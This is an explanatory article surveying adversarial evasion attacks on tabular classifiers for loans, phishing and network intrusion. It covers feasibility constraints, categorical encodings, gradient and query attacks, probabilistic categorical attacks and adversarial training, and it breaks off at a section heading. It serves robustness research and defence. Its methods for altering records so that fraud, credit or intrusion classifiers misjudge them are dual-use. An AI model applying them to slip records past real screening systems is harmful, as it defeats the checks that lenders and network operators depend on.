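# Adversarial attacks on tabular data with categorical features and dependent columns

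## Tabular records, classifiers and evasion attacks

In tabular data, each row, or record, describes one thing, such as a loan application, a patient or a network connection, and each column holds one property of it. A tabular classifier learns from past records with known outcomes, then assigns each new record to a class, such as repaid or defaulted for a loan, or harmless or malicious for a connection. In an evasion attack, someone alters a record so that a trained classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The altered record is called an adversarial example.

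Most research on adversarial attacks has dealt with images, where a slight change to the pixels nearly always leaves a valid image. Records in a table must follow stricter rules. Some columns are categorical features, whose values are labels from a fixed list with no order, such as the purpose of a loan. Other columns depend on one another, as a monthly instalment depends on the amount borrowed. An attack that ignores these rules can produce a record that no borrower could submit. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes how a monitoring system may then detect the violation, quarantine the record and send back a rejection.

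Research on tabular attacks is scattered across several fields. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies. Twenty-four were on tabular data in general, 19 on cybersecurity (intrusion detection, phishing, spam), five on finance (fraud and credit scoring), and five on other areas, including online advertising and industrial systems. The studies appeared in 46 venues, with 14 studies in cybersecurity outlets and 14 in AI outlets.

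### A loan and its instalment

Suppose a borrower asks for 10,000 at a monthly interest rate of 1%, chooses between a term of 36 months and one of 60, and picks a purpose from the lender's list. The instalment I then follows from the amount L, the monthly rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

| Column | 36-month loan | 60-month loan |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10,000 | 10,000 |
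| Monthly rate | 1% | 1% |
| Term | 36 | 60 |
| Purpose | car | car |
| Instalment | 332.14 | 222.44 |

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, identified the formula among the columns of published loan data from Lending Club, a US lender. They trained a neural network on 915,000 of those loans, about a fifth of which had defaulted. The network takes 47 numbers per loan and returns a probability of default. If the probability reaches a set threshold, the classifier marks the loan for rejection, which gives a risky applicant a motive to lower that probability.

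### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original record, y for its correct class, M for the classifier and δ for the change to the record. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, set the attacker the task of finding a δ that meets three conditions at once. With Ω for the set of constraints, they are:

- M(x + δ) ≠ y: the classifier gets the altered record wrong.
- cost(δ) ≤ B: the change stays within the perturbation budget B.
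- x + δ satisfies Ω: the altered record obeys every constraint.

The budget matters because the task is trivial without one. Simonetto and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a large enough change turns any record into an ordinary member of the other class. If a changed loan application really is safe, the classifier is right to approve it.

Researchers measure the size of a change to a record in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single column, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed records, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of columns that changed. In the loan record, cutting the amount to 9,000 also requires lowering the instalment to 298.93, so any feasible change to the amount has an ℓ0 norm of at least two.

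*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) looks for the smallest perturbation δ, in the ℓ2 norm, that causes a misclassification and satisfies the constraints. From this minimum, a lender can learn how far away the nearest attack lies, whereas a search with a fixed budget shows only whether an attack exists within a given distance.

The standard method for images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update in essentially this form:

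x^(k+1) = Π( x^(k) + α · sign(∇ₓ Loss(θ, x^(k), y)) )

Here x^(k) is the record after k steps, and θ denotes the classifier's internal weights. The loss grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct class y. The loss gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction and rate of change in the loss for a small increase in each column. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and the step size α sets how far every column moves. If a step takes the record outside the permitted distance, the projection Π brings it back.

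Suppose amounts in the lender's data run from 1,000 to 41,000 and the lender rescales every column to run from 0 to 1, so that 10,000 becomes 0.225. The correct class is "default", and the classifier rates smaller loans as safer, so the sign for the amount is −1. With α = 0.01, one step takes the amount to 0.215, or 9,600. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, Π keeps the amount from falling below 8,000.

Mądry and colleagues had good reason to trust PGD, because when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better solutions. But their evidence came from images, and PGD is less suited to loan records because most points within the permitted distance of a record are not possible records.

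PGD also needs white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the classifier's structure and weights and can compute its gradients. Ben-Tov and colleagues assume this too, on the grounds that a defender should plan for the worst case. An attacker with query access can only submit records and see what the classifier returns, which is either a score or just a decision. Query attacks therefore search by trial and error. This is slower, but it also works on classifiers without useful gradients, such as random forests, which average the output of many decision trees.

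An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their knowledge of the columns. Simonetto and colleagues note in their benchmark that in credit scoring, the applicant controls some columns, while the lender computes others internally and keeps the method secret. For example, changing the loan term would change a hidden ratio of instalment to income, even if the applicant didn't know that column existed.

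### Four kinds of constraint

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, work with four kinds of constraint, and the loan record has all of them.

Immutable columns are those the attacker cannot change. The lender sets the interest rate, so the applicant cannot change its value of 1%. In the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues treated all 19 columns under the lender's control as immutable.

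Ranges set a lower and an upper limit. For the Lending Club loans, the limits are each input's minimum and maximum in the training data, which gives 94 bounds for 47 inputs. The blog post *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models* shows why ranges matter with the example of a naive attacker who raises a card payment from 500 to 999,999,999. The database accepts the number and the classifier may label the payment legitimate, but any auditor would stop it.

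Types specify what kind of value a column may hold. For example, the term must be 36 or 60, and the purpose must be one entry from the list. Ranges and types each apply to a single column, and together they make up the structural constraints.

Relational constraints link columns to each other, as the instalment formula does. If an applicant changes the term to 60 months but leaves the instalment at 332.14, the change alters no immutable column and violates no range or type constraint, but the loan is impossible because the instalment no longer matches the term. A relational constraint can also link a record to other records, for instance by requiring each loan to have a unique reference number.

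A record is feasible when it satisfies every constraint that a given study imposes, so a feasible record can still break a rule that the study left out. The number of constraints varies widely between datasets. Simonetto and colleagues identified ten relations in the Lending Club data and 360 in a dataset of botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers).

### Turning categories into numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so a purpose such as "car" needs a numerical form. Numbering the purposes, with 1 for car, 2 for medical and 3 for wedding, would place medical halfway between the other two. Guo and Berkhahn (2016) point out in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* that numbering red, blue and yellow as 1, 2 and 3 does not make blue the average of red and yellow.

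One-hot encoding avoids the false order by writing each category as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With four purposes on the list, car is (1, 0, 0, 0) and medical is (0, 1, 0, 0). Ben-Tov and colleagues describe the structural constraint this adds, which is that every entry must be 0 or 1 and exactly one must be 1. A vector such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) therefore doesn't represent any purpose. Any two categories are √2 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so the encoding carries no information about which purposes are similar.

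Learned embeddings supply that information. Each category gets a short vector, and training adjusts the vectors so that categories with similar effects on the output tend to end up close together. Guo and Berkhahn showed that this is equivalent to adding a linear layer on top of the one-hot vector. Multiplying a table of weights by a vector with a single 1 selects one row of the table, which is the embedding. In their sales-forecasting data, ten numbers replaced a one-hot vector of 1,115 entries, one for each shop. Using embeddings changes less for an attacker than it seems to, because although embedding space is continuous and has gradients everywhere, only four points in it correspond to a purpose when the list has four purposes.

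### From a list of numbers back to a loan

The feature space consists of the numerical records that a model reads, and the problem space consists of the real objects behind them, such as a borrower's application. A feature mapping φ converts an object z to its record x = φ(z). An attacker who has an adversarial record needs to find an object that produces it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain that this is hard because φ has no inverse for software and many other objects, so the record doesn't show how to build the object it describes.

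Constraints rule out some impossible records. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a phishing page whose altered record has 100% empty links and 20% external links. No web page can have both, and a relational constraint would exclude such a record.

A record can satisfy every constraint and still be impossible to produce in practice. Suppose a lender charges 1.1% a month on its longer loans, and an attack on the loan record sets the term to 60 months and the instalment to 222.44 but leaves the monthly rate at 1%. The altered record satisfies every constraint. But when the borrower applies for 60 months, the lender recalculates the instalment at its own rate, and the classifier receives a record with a rate of 1.1% and an instalment of 228.56, which the attacker never tested.

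Pierazzi and colleagues call such knock-on changes side-effect features. These changes follow no gradient, so they may help the attack or ruin it. Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that an attack can succeed in the problem space only if one succeeds in feature space under the feature-space constraints. This condition is also sufficient if the attacker knows how to make any permitted feature change in the real object. Someone editing an image can nearly do this because they can set each pixel independently, but a borrower cannot set an interest rate directly. The altered object must also still serve its purpose. An applicant who cuts the request to 1,000 may well be approved, but won't get the loan they wanted.

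### Counting successes

Suppose an attacker works on ten applications, all of which the classifier correctly rejects at the start. The attack returns ten altered records:

| | Feasible | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 2 | 4 |
| Still classified correctly | 3 | 1 |

Counting every misclassification would give the attack a success rate of 60%. The feasible success rate counts only misclassified records that are also feasible, and here it is 20%. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked records still classified correctly, with infeasible outputs counted as failures of the attack, so here it is 80%. Simonetto and colleagues apply this rule in their benchmark by replacing each infeasible output with the original record.

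The two figures add up to 100% only because the classifier classified all ten applications correctly before the attack. If it had wrongly approved one, Simonetto and colleagues, in their 2024 attack paper, would not have attacked that application, and robust accuracy would have started at 90%. Their robust accuracies therefore need to be read alongside the accuracy on unaltered records. Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used. A figure of 80% means that this attack failed on eight applications, but a stronger one might succeed on some of them.

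An attack's success rate can depend on whether it counts altered records that violate the dataset's constraints. When Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD on 4,000 Lending Club applications in 2021, the classifier misclassified 22.20% of them after the attack. None of the altered records satisfied the constraints, so the feasible success rate was zero.

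## Why gradient steps fail on categories and linked columns

Plain PGD produced no feasible loan applications because it treats a record as a set of independent numbers, each of which can change by a tiny amount. This is nearly true of pixels, but a loan's purpose can only switch from one label to another, and its instalment has to match the amount, rate and term. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that applying unrestricted image attacks directly to tables often yields unrealistic records.

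### A category can only jump

Suppose the lender's list has three purposes, car, medical and wedding, and car is encoded as (1, 0, 0). The gradient has one slope for each entry. If the loss increases as the car entry falls and the other two rise, a PGD step with α = 0.1 gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). This vector doesn't represent any purpose, so the attacker has to convert it to one that does, usually by setting the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. The result is (1, 0, 0), so the purpose is still car.

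Taking more steps helps only if the perturbation budget is large enough. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, PGD can get no further than (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), where car still has the largest entry. The medical entry can exceed the car entry only if the budget is greater than 0.5.

The ℓ2 norm gives a similar threshold. The nearest point at which car and medical tie is (0.5, 0.5, 0), at a distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, and a full switch to (0, 1, 0) is a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 therefore rules out every change of category, however many steps the attack takes. If loan amounts span 40,000 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the same budget allows a change of 20,000. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) explain in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that an attack must therefore either severely restrict changes of category or allow disproportionately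 large changes elsewhere.

A bigger budget removes this barrier, but the slope is still unreliable because it describes only an infinitesimal change. Let t be the record's position between car (t = 0) and medical (t = 1), and suppose the loss along the way is 0.5 + t − 1.2t². The slope at car is 1, so a straight-line forecast puts the loss at medical at 1.5. The real loss there is 0.3, lower than at the start, so the switch makes the classifier more confident in the correct class. Such curves are possible because the classifier was trained only on whole categories, not on the values in between.

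Numbering the purposes 1, 2 and 3 doesn't help either, because a step from 1 to 1.2 rounds back to 1. The numbers also impose a false order, which is why *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) favors one-hot encoding, even though it creates many more columns.

### Equations, inequalities and if-then rules

If a borrower raises a 36-month loan from 10,000 to 10,100 at 1% monthly interest, the monthly instalment must rise from 332.14 to 335.46. PGD cannot enforce this. It sets the direction of change for each column separately, and how far the instalment moves depends on the step size and the column's range, not on the instalment formula.

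If a PGD step with α = 0.01 lowers the amount to 9,600, the correct instalment is 318.86. If instalments in the lender's data span 1,400, the same step moves the instalment by 14, either to 318.14, which is 0.72 too low, or to 346.14, which is 27.28 too high. The record is therefore impossible even when the instalment falls with the amount, as it should.

The attack is unlikely to hit the right value by luck. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 lets the amount range from 8,000 to 12,000 and the instalment move by up to 70 in either direction. Only one instalment is correct for each amount. If the lender's check allows an error of 0.01 either way, the accepted values cover 0.02 of an interval 140 wide, so a random instalment passes about once in 7,000 tries. With a second, independent equation that has the same odds, a random attempt would satisfy both about once in 49 million tries.

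Sum constraints can be even harder to satisfy. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a total debt that equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt. Suppose the three columns share one scale and a PGD step moves each of them by 100. The sum of the mortgage and credit card debts then changes by 200, −200 or 0, while the total changes by 100 or −100, so no combination of signs keeps the two equal.

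Network traffic data also has equations of this kind. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, notes that some columns describing a network flow (the traffic of one connection) are exact functions of others. For example, a flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes averages 500 bytes per packet. If an attack changes the record to 11 packets and 5,200 bytes, the average must fall to 472.7, but an attack that changes each column separately may well raise it to 520. None of the five attacks in the study accounted for such rules.

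*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also attacks rescaled columns without guaranteeing that a real flow could produce the result. It justifies this by saying that its changes, at most 0.1 after rescaling, correspond to modest changes in timing, size or packet count. That may be true of each column separately, but even a small change to one column can break an equation that links it to others.

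Inequalities leave an attack far more room than equations do, because they only cut off one side of the space instead of confining the attack to a thin line. For example, a borrower's open credit accounts cannot outnumber all the accounts the borrower has ever had. If an attack may change each number by up to 5, a borrower with 8 open accounts out of 20 always stays within this rule, since the worst result is 13 out of 15. For a borrower with 19 open accounts out of 20, about 60% of the combinations within the same limits obey the rule, treating both columns as continuous.

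If-then rules cause a different problem. Suppose the lender has a rule that if a loan's term is 60 months, its rate is 1.1% a month. If an attacker scores a record 0 when the rule holds and 1 when it fails, the score is constant except where it jumps between the two values. Its gradient is therefore zero or undefined, so it cannot guide the attack.

Measuring the size of the violation helps only a little. A 60-month loan at 1% falls short by 0.1 percentage points, and the slope of that shortfall shows that a higher rate would fix it. But the lender sets the rate, so the applicant can't raise it. The applicant can only go back to 36 months, and the slope doesn't point there, because a term of 59.9 months is no closer to satisfying the rule. The slope also doesn't reveal the problem in advance, because the shortfall stays at zero from 36 months until the term jumps to 60.

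### Euros, months and labels in one distance

The budget is a single number that limits the size of a change, so calculating that size means adding up columns that have no common unit. For example, a borrower might ask for 1,000 euros more, extend the term from 36 to 60 months and change the purpose from car to medical. The instalment would also change, but the table leaves it out.

| Change | Raw units | Numbers rescaled to 0–1 |
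|---|---|---|
| Amount, +1,000 euros | 1,000 | 0.025 |
| Term, +24 months | 24 | 1 |
| Purpose, car to medical | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Total ℓ2 distance | 1,000.29 | 1.73 |

In raw units, the amount accounts for almost the entire distance, and changes to the term and purpose add very little. After rescaling, the amount contributes hardly anything. Neither distance measures how hard each change would be for the borrower or how suspicious it would look to the lender.

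Rescaling also makes the distance depend on other people's loans. If one customer borrowed 401,000 euros, the range of amounts would grow from 40,000 to 400,000, and an extra 1,000 euros would change the scaled amount by 0.0025 instead of 0.025. The one-hot columns can be rescaled just as easily. Multiplying them by 0.3 reduces the ℓ2 distance of a switch from 1.41 to 0.42, so a budget of 0.5 that had ruled out every switch now allows one.

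Counting changed columns with the ℓ0 norm avoids the problem of units but doesn't account for what a change means. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one column has changed, but the applicant is now a higher risk, and a lender would be right to refuse the loan.

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* suggests exploring Gower's distance, a 1971 measure for mixed data, as an alternative. It divides each numerical difference by the column's range, counts each changed category as 1, and averages over the columns. This doesn't treat categories as numbers, but it makes a switch from car to medical count as much as raising a loan from 1,000 euros to 41,000, which is no less arbitrary.

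### Which columns the attacks change

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, measured how often image-style attacks change each type of column. They ran five white-box attacks on four models and 11 datasets:

- FGSM takes a single step along the sign of the gradient and spends the whole budget on it.
- BIM covers the same distance in ten smaller steps.
- PGD works like BIM but starts from a random point within the budget.
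- DeepFool treats the boundary between classes as locally flat and heads for the nearest point on it, to keep the ℓ2 distance small.
- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises the ℓ2 distance plus a term that rewards misclassification.

The models were logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns, and three neural networks: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the basic type, and two transformers for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. Eight of the datasets contain only numbers. The other three also have categories: Adult (census records), COMPAS (criminal justice) and Electricity.

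Adult shows the imbalance most clearly. One-hot encoding turns its eight categorical features into 99 columns, and only six other columns are numerical. The table gives the share of these 105 columns that each method changed, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD. The last row is random noise, which He, Ouyang and colleagues included for comparison.

| Method | Logistic regression | MLP | TabTransformer | FT-Transformer |
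|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.9% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| BIM | 42.9% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| DeepFool | 32.7% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| PGD | 42.9% | 51.8% | 53.0% | 52.3% |
| Random noise | 52.2% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 52.1% |

The six numerical columns make up 5.7% of the total, so FGSM, BIM and DeepFool changed few other columns when they attacked the neural networks. On Adult and COMPAS, FGSM and BIM altered between 72% and 99% of the numerical columns and at most 1% of the categorical ones. On Electricity, which has seven encoded columns of each type, they altered 99% of the numerical columns and none of the categorical ones. The table omits C&W because its published results conflict. According to the paper's text, C&W changed 0–2% of columns overall, but in the full results it changed nearly all of Adult's columns, in one case by a total distance that rounds to zero.

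He, Ouyang and colleagues attribute the neglect of categories to the size of the change required, since switching a category flips at least two one-hot entries. This could explain DeepFool's behaviour, because DeepFool looks for a small ℓ2 distance, but it doesn't explain FGSM's. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 applies to each column separately, and FGSM moves any column whose slope is not zero, unless the move would take it outside the range from 0 to 1. More likely, the slopes for the categorical columns were exactly zero. That would happen if the software converted each one-hot vector back into a label before the network read it, because a small change to the vector leaves the label the same.

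PGD is the exception. It changed about half of the categorical columns on every model. He, Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its projection, which they consider well suited to one-hot columns. But BIM also returns to the permitted distance after each step, and it did not change the categories. The main difference between the two is PGD's random start, which moves every column before the attack computes any gradient.

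The figures fit this explanation closely. Random noise lowers a one-hot entry of 0 half of the time, and clipping then returns it to 0. The noise should therefore change about half of the 99 categorical columns and nearly all of the six numerical ones, or about 52% of the total. Both noise and PGD changed that share on the neural networks. On logistic regression, where every column with a non-zero weight has a non-zero gradient, PGD changed exactly the same share as FGSM.

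PGD also didn't switch any categories on Adult. With a budget of 0.3, the original category's entry stays at 0.7 or higher and no other entry can exceed 0.3, so choosing the largest entry would restore all eight original categories. FGSM and PGD each reached a success rate of 99.97% against logistic regression on Adult, but the benchmark counts all misclassified records, including infeasible ones.

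Its success rates also include records that the model got wrong before the attack. On the software dataset jm1, C&W had a success rate of 19.25% against logistic regression, with a distance of zero. The model's accuracy was 80.75%, so it already got 19.25% of records wrong and the attack added no errors.

Numerical changes can also break structural constraints. In an example from He, Ouyang and colleagues, a German loan's duration rises from 24 months to 31.3, its amount rises from 2,384 marks to 4,606, and the borrower's age falls from 64 to 58.6, while all five categories stay the same. An applicant cannot become five years younger, and a duration in whole months cannot be 31.3, although the researchers describe such changes as minor and realistic.

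The benchmark uses a statistical test to detect broken links between columns. The test flags a record as an outlier if it lies too far out, using a distance that accounts for how columns vary together. On COMPAS, it flagged at least 99% of the records from FGSM, BIM and PGD, but only 6–9% of those from C&W, which barely changed the records. The test cannot identify which links broke, and fractional categories may also have triggered it.

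### The same failure without gradients

An attack can avoid gradients and still produce impossible records. HopSkipJump needs only the class the model returns for each query. It refines an earlier method, which starts with a large change that causes a misclassification and then shrinks that change while keeping the record misclassified.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tried HopSkipJump on 1,000 network flows. The classifier was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and has no gradient to follow. Its inputs were two numerical features (the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (the protocol and the connection's state). One possible state is RST, which means that one side reset the connection.

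In a valid record, one of the State columns is 1 and the others are 0. After the standard, unconstrained attack, individual entries reached 247,739, and every State column averaged above 700. Nothing in the attack specified that these columns together encode one category, or that their values must be 0 or 1.

The constrained version of HopSkipJump adds a projection after the attack, which rounds the byte count to a whole number and then sets the largest entry of each category to 1 and the others to 0. The State columns were valid again, and the attack had moved some flows to a different state. The number of flows in state RST fell from 371 to 257. The RST column changed 126 times, which is more than the net loss of 114, so some flows must also have moved into RST. Others moved to states that were absent from the original sample, such as CLO and URH.

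The projection added almost no time, with a total of 196.4 seconds against 192.6 for the unconstrained attack. But the share of flows whose prediction changed fell from 81.8% to 42.9%. HopSkipJump searches for records just across the class boundary, and projecting them afterwards can move them back over it. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing validity at every step instead.

Even the 42.9% is not a success rate for feasible traffic, because the projection treats each feature separately. It would accept a UDP flow with the state RST, although only TCP has such resets. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between columns to future work.

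They also tested ZOO, a query attack that estimates the gradient by changing columns slightly and comparing the model's outputs. It changed no predictions, probably because a decision tree's output can change only when a value crosses one of the tree's thresholds, which a small change usually doesn't do. Estimating the gradient therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty with small steps.

An attack can keep categories valid and still be effective. A2PM, which uses information about how the data are distributed, changed 89.2% of the predictions in 0.17 seconds, outperforming even the unconstrained HopSkipJump.

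The choice of attack therefore greatly affected how safe the classifier appeared. Silva and colleagues score robustness from 0 to 100 and heavily discount attacks whose records are invalid or far from the originals. CatBoost scored 73 against the strongest unconstrained attack, which they class as "robust". Its worst-case score against A2PM and the constrained attacks was 13.

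## Probability relaxations and greedy search for purely categorical records

When every column is categorical, the natural perturbation budget is a limit on the number of changed columns (the ℓ0 norm). The attacker must choose which columns to change and which labels to put in them. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) turns this choice into a continuous problem by giving every label a probability and adjusting the probabilities by gradient. Greedy search instead tries actual label changes and keeps the best one in each round.

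### A probability for every label

The Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack (PCAA) gives each column its own list of probabilities. For a loan's purpose, the list might be 0.6 for car, 0.3 for medical and 0.1 for wedding. Drawing one label per column, independently of the other columns, produces a record x′ made up of real labels. PCAA looks for the probabilities π that give such records a high loss on average:

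maximise over π: E[ Loss(M(x′), y) ], subject to Pr( ‖x′ − x‖₀ > ε ) ≤ δ

Here ε is the permitted number of changed columns, and δ is the largest acceptable chance that a draw exceeds it.

Gradient ascent cannot use this limit directly, so PCAA replaces it with a penalty based on cross-entropy. If a column keeps its original label with probability q, its cross-entropy is −ln q, which is zero when the column is certain to stay the same and grows as a change becomes more likely. PCAA sums the cross-entropies of all columns and penalises any excess over a threshold ζ.

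The summed cross-entropy is a loose substitute for the expected number of changes, which is the sum of 1 − q over all columns. Since −ln q is never smaller than 1 − q, keeping the cross-entropy below ζ also keeps the expected number of changes below ζ. But the cross-entropy penalises one near-certain switch much more than many unlikely ones, even when the expected number of changes is about the same. Ten columns that each switch with a probability of 10% make one expected change and have a total cross-entropy of 1.05, while a single column that switches with a probability of 99% makes 0.99 expected changes and has a cross-entropy of 4.61.

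### Averaged losses and blended inputs

PCAA's objective is easy to confuse with a relaxation that feeds the model a blend of labels, such as (0.5, 0.5). Suppose a column has two labels, and the loss is 0.2 at the original label, 0.3 at the other, and 0.9 at the halfway blend.

| Weight on the second label | Average of the two real losses | Loss of the blended input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
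| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a categorical feature has two labels with losses of 0.2 and 0.3, an attack that blends the labels in the input can reach a loss of 0.9 and seem to have succeeded. The loss drops to 0.2 or 0.3 when the attack rounds the blend to a real label. An average of the losses at the two labels never exceeds 0.3, because it uses the model's output only at real labels. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* makes the general point that gradient methods in discrete spaces pass through infeasible regions.

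Averaging is just as safe with many columns, as long as there is no budget. If all columns but one keep their probabilities, the expected loss is a weighted average over the remaining column's labels, so putting all the weight on the label with the highest expected loss can't lower it. Repeating this for each column in turn produces a real record whose loss is at least as high as the average that PCAA started from.

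A budget on the expected number of changes can make fractional solutions optimal again. Suppose a record has two columns, the loss is 1 if both change and 0 otherwise, and the attacker may make one change. Every record within the budget has a loss of 0. But if each column changes with probability 0.5, the expected number of changes is one and the average loss is 0.25, because a quarter of the draws change both columns. The entire gain comes from records that exceed the budget, so PCAA must recheck the number of changes in each record it finally draws.

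### Following a gradient through random draws

Computing the average loss exactly would require running the model on every combination of labels, or 10²⁰ records for 20 columns with 10 labels each. PCAA instead estimates the average from random draws. An ordinary draw has no useful gradient, because a small change in probability, such as raising "medical" from 0.30 to 0.31, usually leaves the drawn label the same.

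The Gumbel-softmax device solves this by separating the randomness from the probabilities. For each label, the attack draws a number g from the Gumbel distribution, by taking a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). It then adds g to the logarithm of the label's probability. As *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics* (2025) explains, picking the label with the highest total is the same as drawing from the original probabilities. Gumbel-softmax replaces this winner-takes-all choice with shares that add up to 1:

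share of label j = exp((ln π_j + g_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp((ln π_k + g_k)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the labels share the total. In the example below, the random numbers are 0.2 for car, 1.5 for medical and −0.3 for wedding.

| | Car | Medical | Wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Log-probability plus noise | −0.31 | 0.30 | −2.60 |
| Share at τ = 1 | 0.341 | 0.625 | 0.034 |
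| Share at τ = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.000 |

The shares change smoothly with the probabilities, so the attack can follow a gradient through them. PCAA averages this gradient over several sets of random numbers. But the model's input is now a blend of labels, (0.341, 0.625, 0.034). PCAA's objective averages over real labels, but its gradients come from these blended inputs, so a false peak like the 0.9 above can still mislead the search. A lower temperature brings the input closer to a real label but can weaken the gradient. Here, the slope of medical's share with respect to its log-probability falls from 0.23 at τ = 1 to 0.02 at τ = 0.1.

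To get a final record, PCAA draws 100 records from the optimised probabilities. It repeats the whole process for several values of ζ, and the attack succeeds if the model misclassifies any record that stays within the budget. Xu and colleagues plotted the probabilities for a sample of columns and found that one label in each was far more probable than the rest, so most draws would be alike.

An earlier attack on discrete data, *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), used the same technique to train a network that chooses replacement words in text. During training, the classifier again receives a blend, in this case a weighted sum of word embeddings. LCSA, an attack that carries changes through to dependent columns, also blends embeddings.

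More recent work on tables uses Gumbel-softmax for counterfactual explanations, which show people what change to their record would have altered a decision. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) picks the label with the largest share at the end. *ElliCE* (2026) also draws real labels during the optimisation, while holding the numerical columns fixed.

### PCAA against four searches

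Xu and colleagues attacked three classifiers. The first classifies security logs from an intrusion prevention system (IPS), the data closest to a table, with 20 columns that each have 1,103 possible labels. The second classifies news text from the AG's News collection, where each character has 70 possible substitutes. The third classifies gene fragments from the Splice dataset, with 60 columns that each have five possible labels.

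They compared PCAA with four searches that first select as many columns as the budget allows. Two rank columns by trying every label, and two rank them by gradient. Each search then either tests all combinations of labels in the selected columns or chooses labels greedily, one column at a time. The table gives success rates and average running times with three changes allowed.

| Method | IPS | AG's News | Splice |
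|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by trial, all combinations | over 10 hours | 75.87%, 356 s | 86.59%, 1.36 s |
| Ranked by trial, greedy | 79.44%, 39.9 s | 66.33%, 15.5 s | 78.18%, 0.92 s |
| Ranked by gradient, all combinations | over 10 hours | 67.79%, 151 s | 72.82%, 0.25 s |
| Ranked by gradient, greedy | 70.76%, 2.94 s | 56.11%, 0.51 s | 70.31%, 0.03 s |
| PCAA | 88.37%, 13.0 s | 76.71%, 19.2 s | 86.12%, 3.18 s |

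PCAA's advantage is greatest where columns have many labels. On Splice, testing all combinations worked as well as PCAA and took less than half the time. But PCAA's running time barely depends on the budget. On IPS, it stayed between 12 and 15 seconds for budgets of one to five changes, while testing all combinations took 2,028 seconds for a budget of two.

With a single change allowed, PCAA succeeded on 46.31% of AG's News records, while the search that ranks columns by trial succeeded on only 41.22%. This is odd because the search tests every possible change and keeps the one with the highest loss, which should leave PCAA little room to improve on it. Part of the gap may come from how each method counts success. PCAA succeeds if any of its draws is misclassified, but the search checks only the record with the highest loss, which the model can still classify correctly when there are more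 than two classes.

### Training on the attack's own records

PCAA can process many records at once, which makes it practical for adversarial training, where a model learns from new adversarial examples at every step. Xu and colleagues find the attack probabilities for each record in a batch, sample altered records from those probabilities, and update the model to classify the altered records correctly.

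On AG's News, this cut the error rate under PCAA from 80.75% to 49.50%, but raised the error rate on unaltered text from 8.70% to 14.62%. Training on examples from HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose character swaps, raised the error rate on unaltered text about as much, to 13.99%, but cut the error rate under PCAA only to 63.47%.

On film reviews from IMDB, PCAA training did slightly worse than ASCC, a text defence that relies on similar words having similar embeddings. Under a genetic attack, which evolves word substitutions by trial and error, one model's error rate was 22.32% with PCAA training and 20.05% with ASCC.

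All the evidence for this defence comes from text. Xu and colleagues left out IPS and Splice, saying each had at most 1,000 samples, although elsewhere they list 242,467 instances for IPS and 3,190 for Splice. It is therefore still unknown whether the training protects a classifier of tabular records.

They also left certified defences to future work. These defences prove that no attack within a given budget can succeed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) provides such proofs for records that mix numbers and categories. Its method adds random changes to the input and derives a guarantee from how the model responds. On the Adult census data, it certified over 30% of records against numerical changes of up to 1.9 in ℓ2 distance when the categories were fixed. When an attacker could also change two categories, it certified none beyond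 a distance of 0.75.

### Greedy search and diminishing returns

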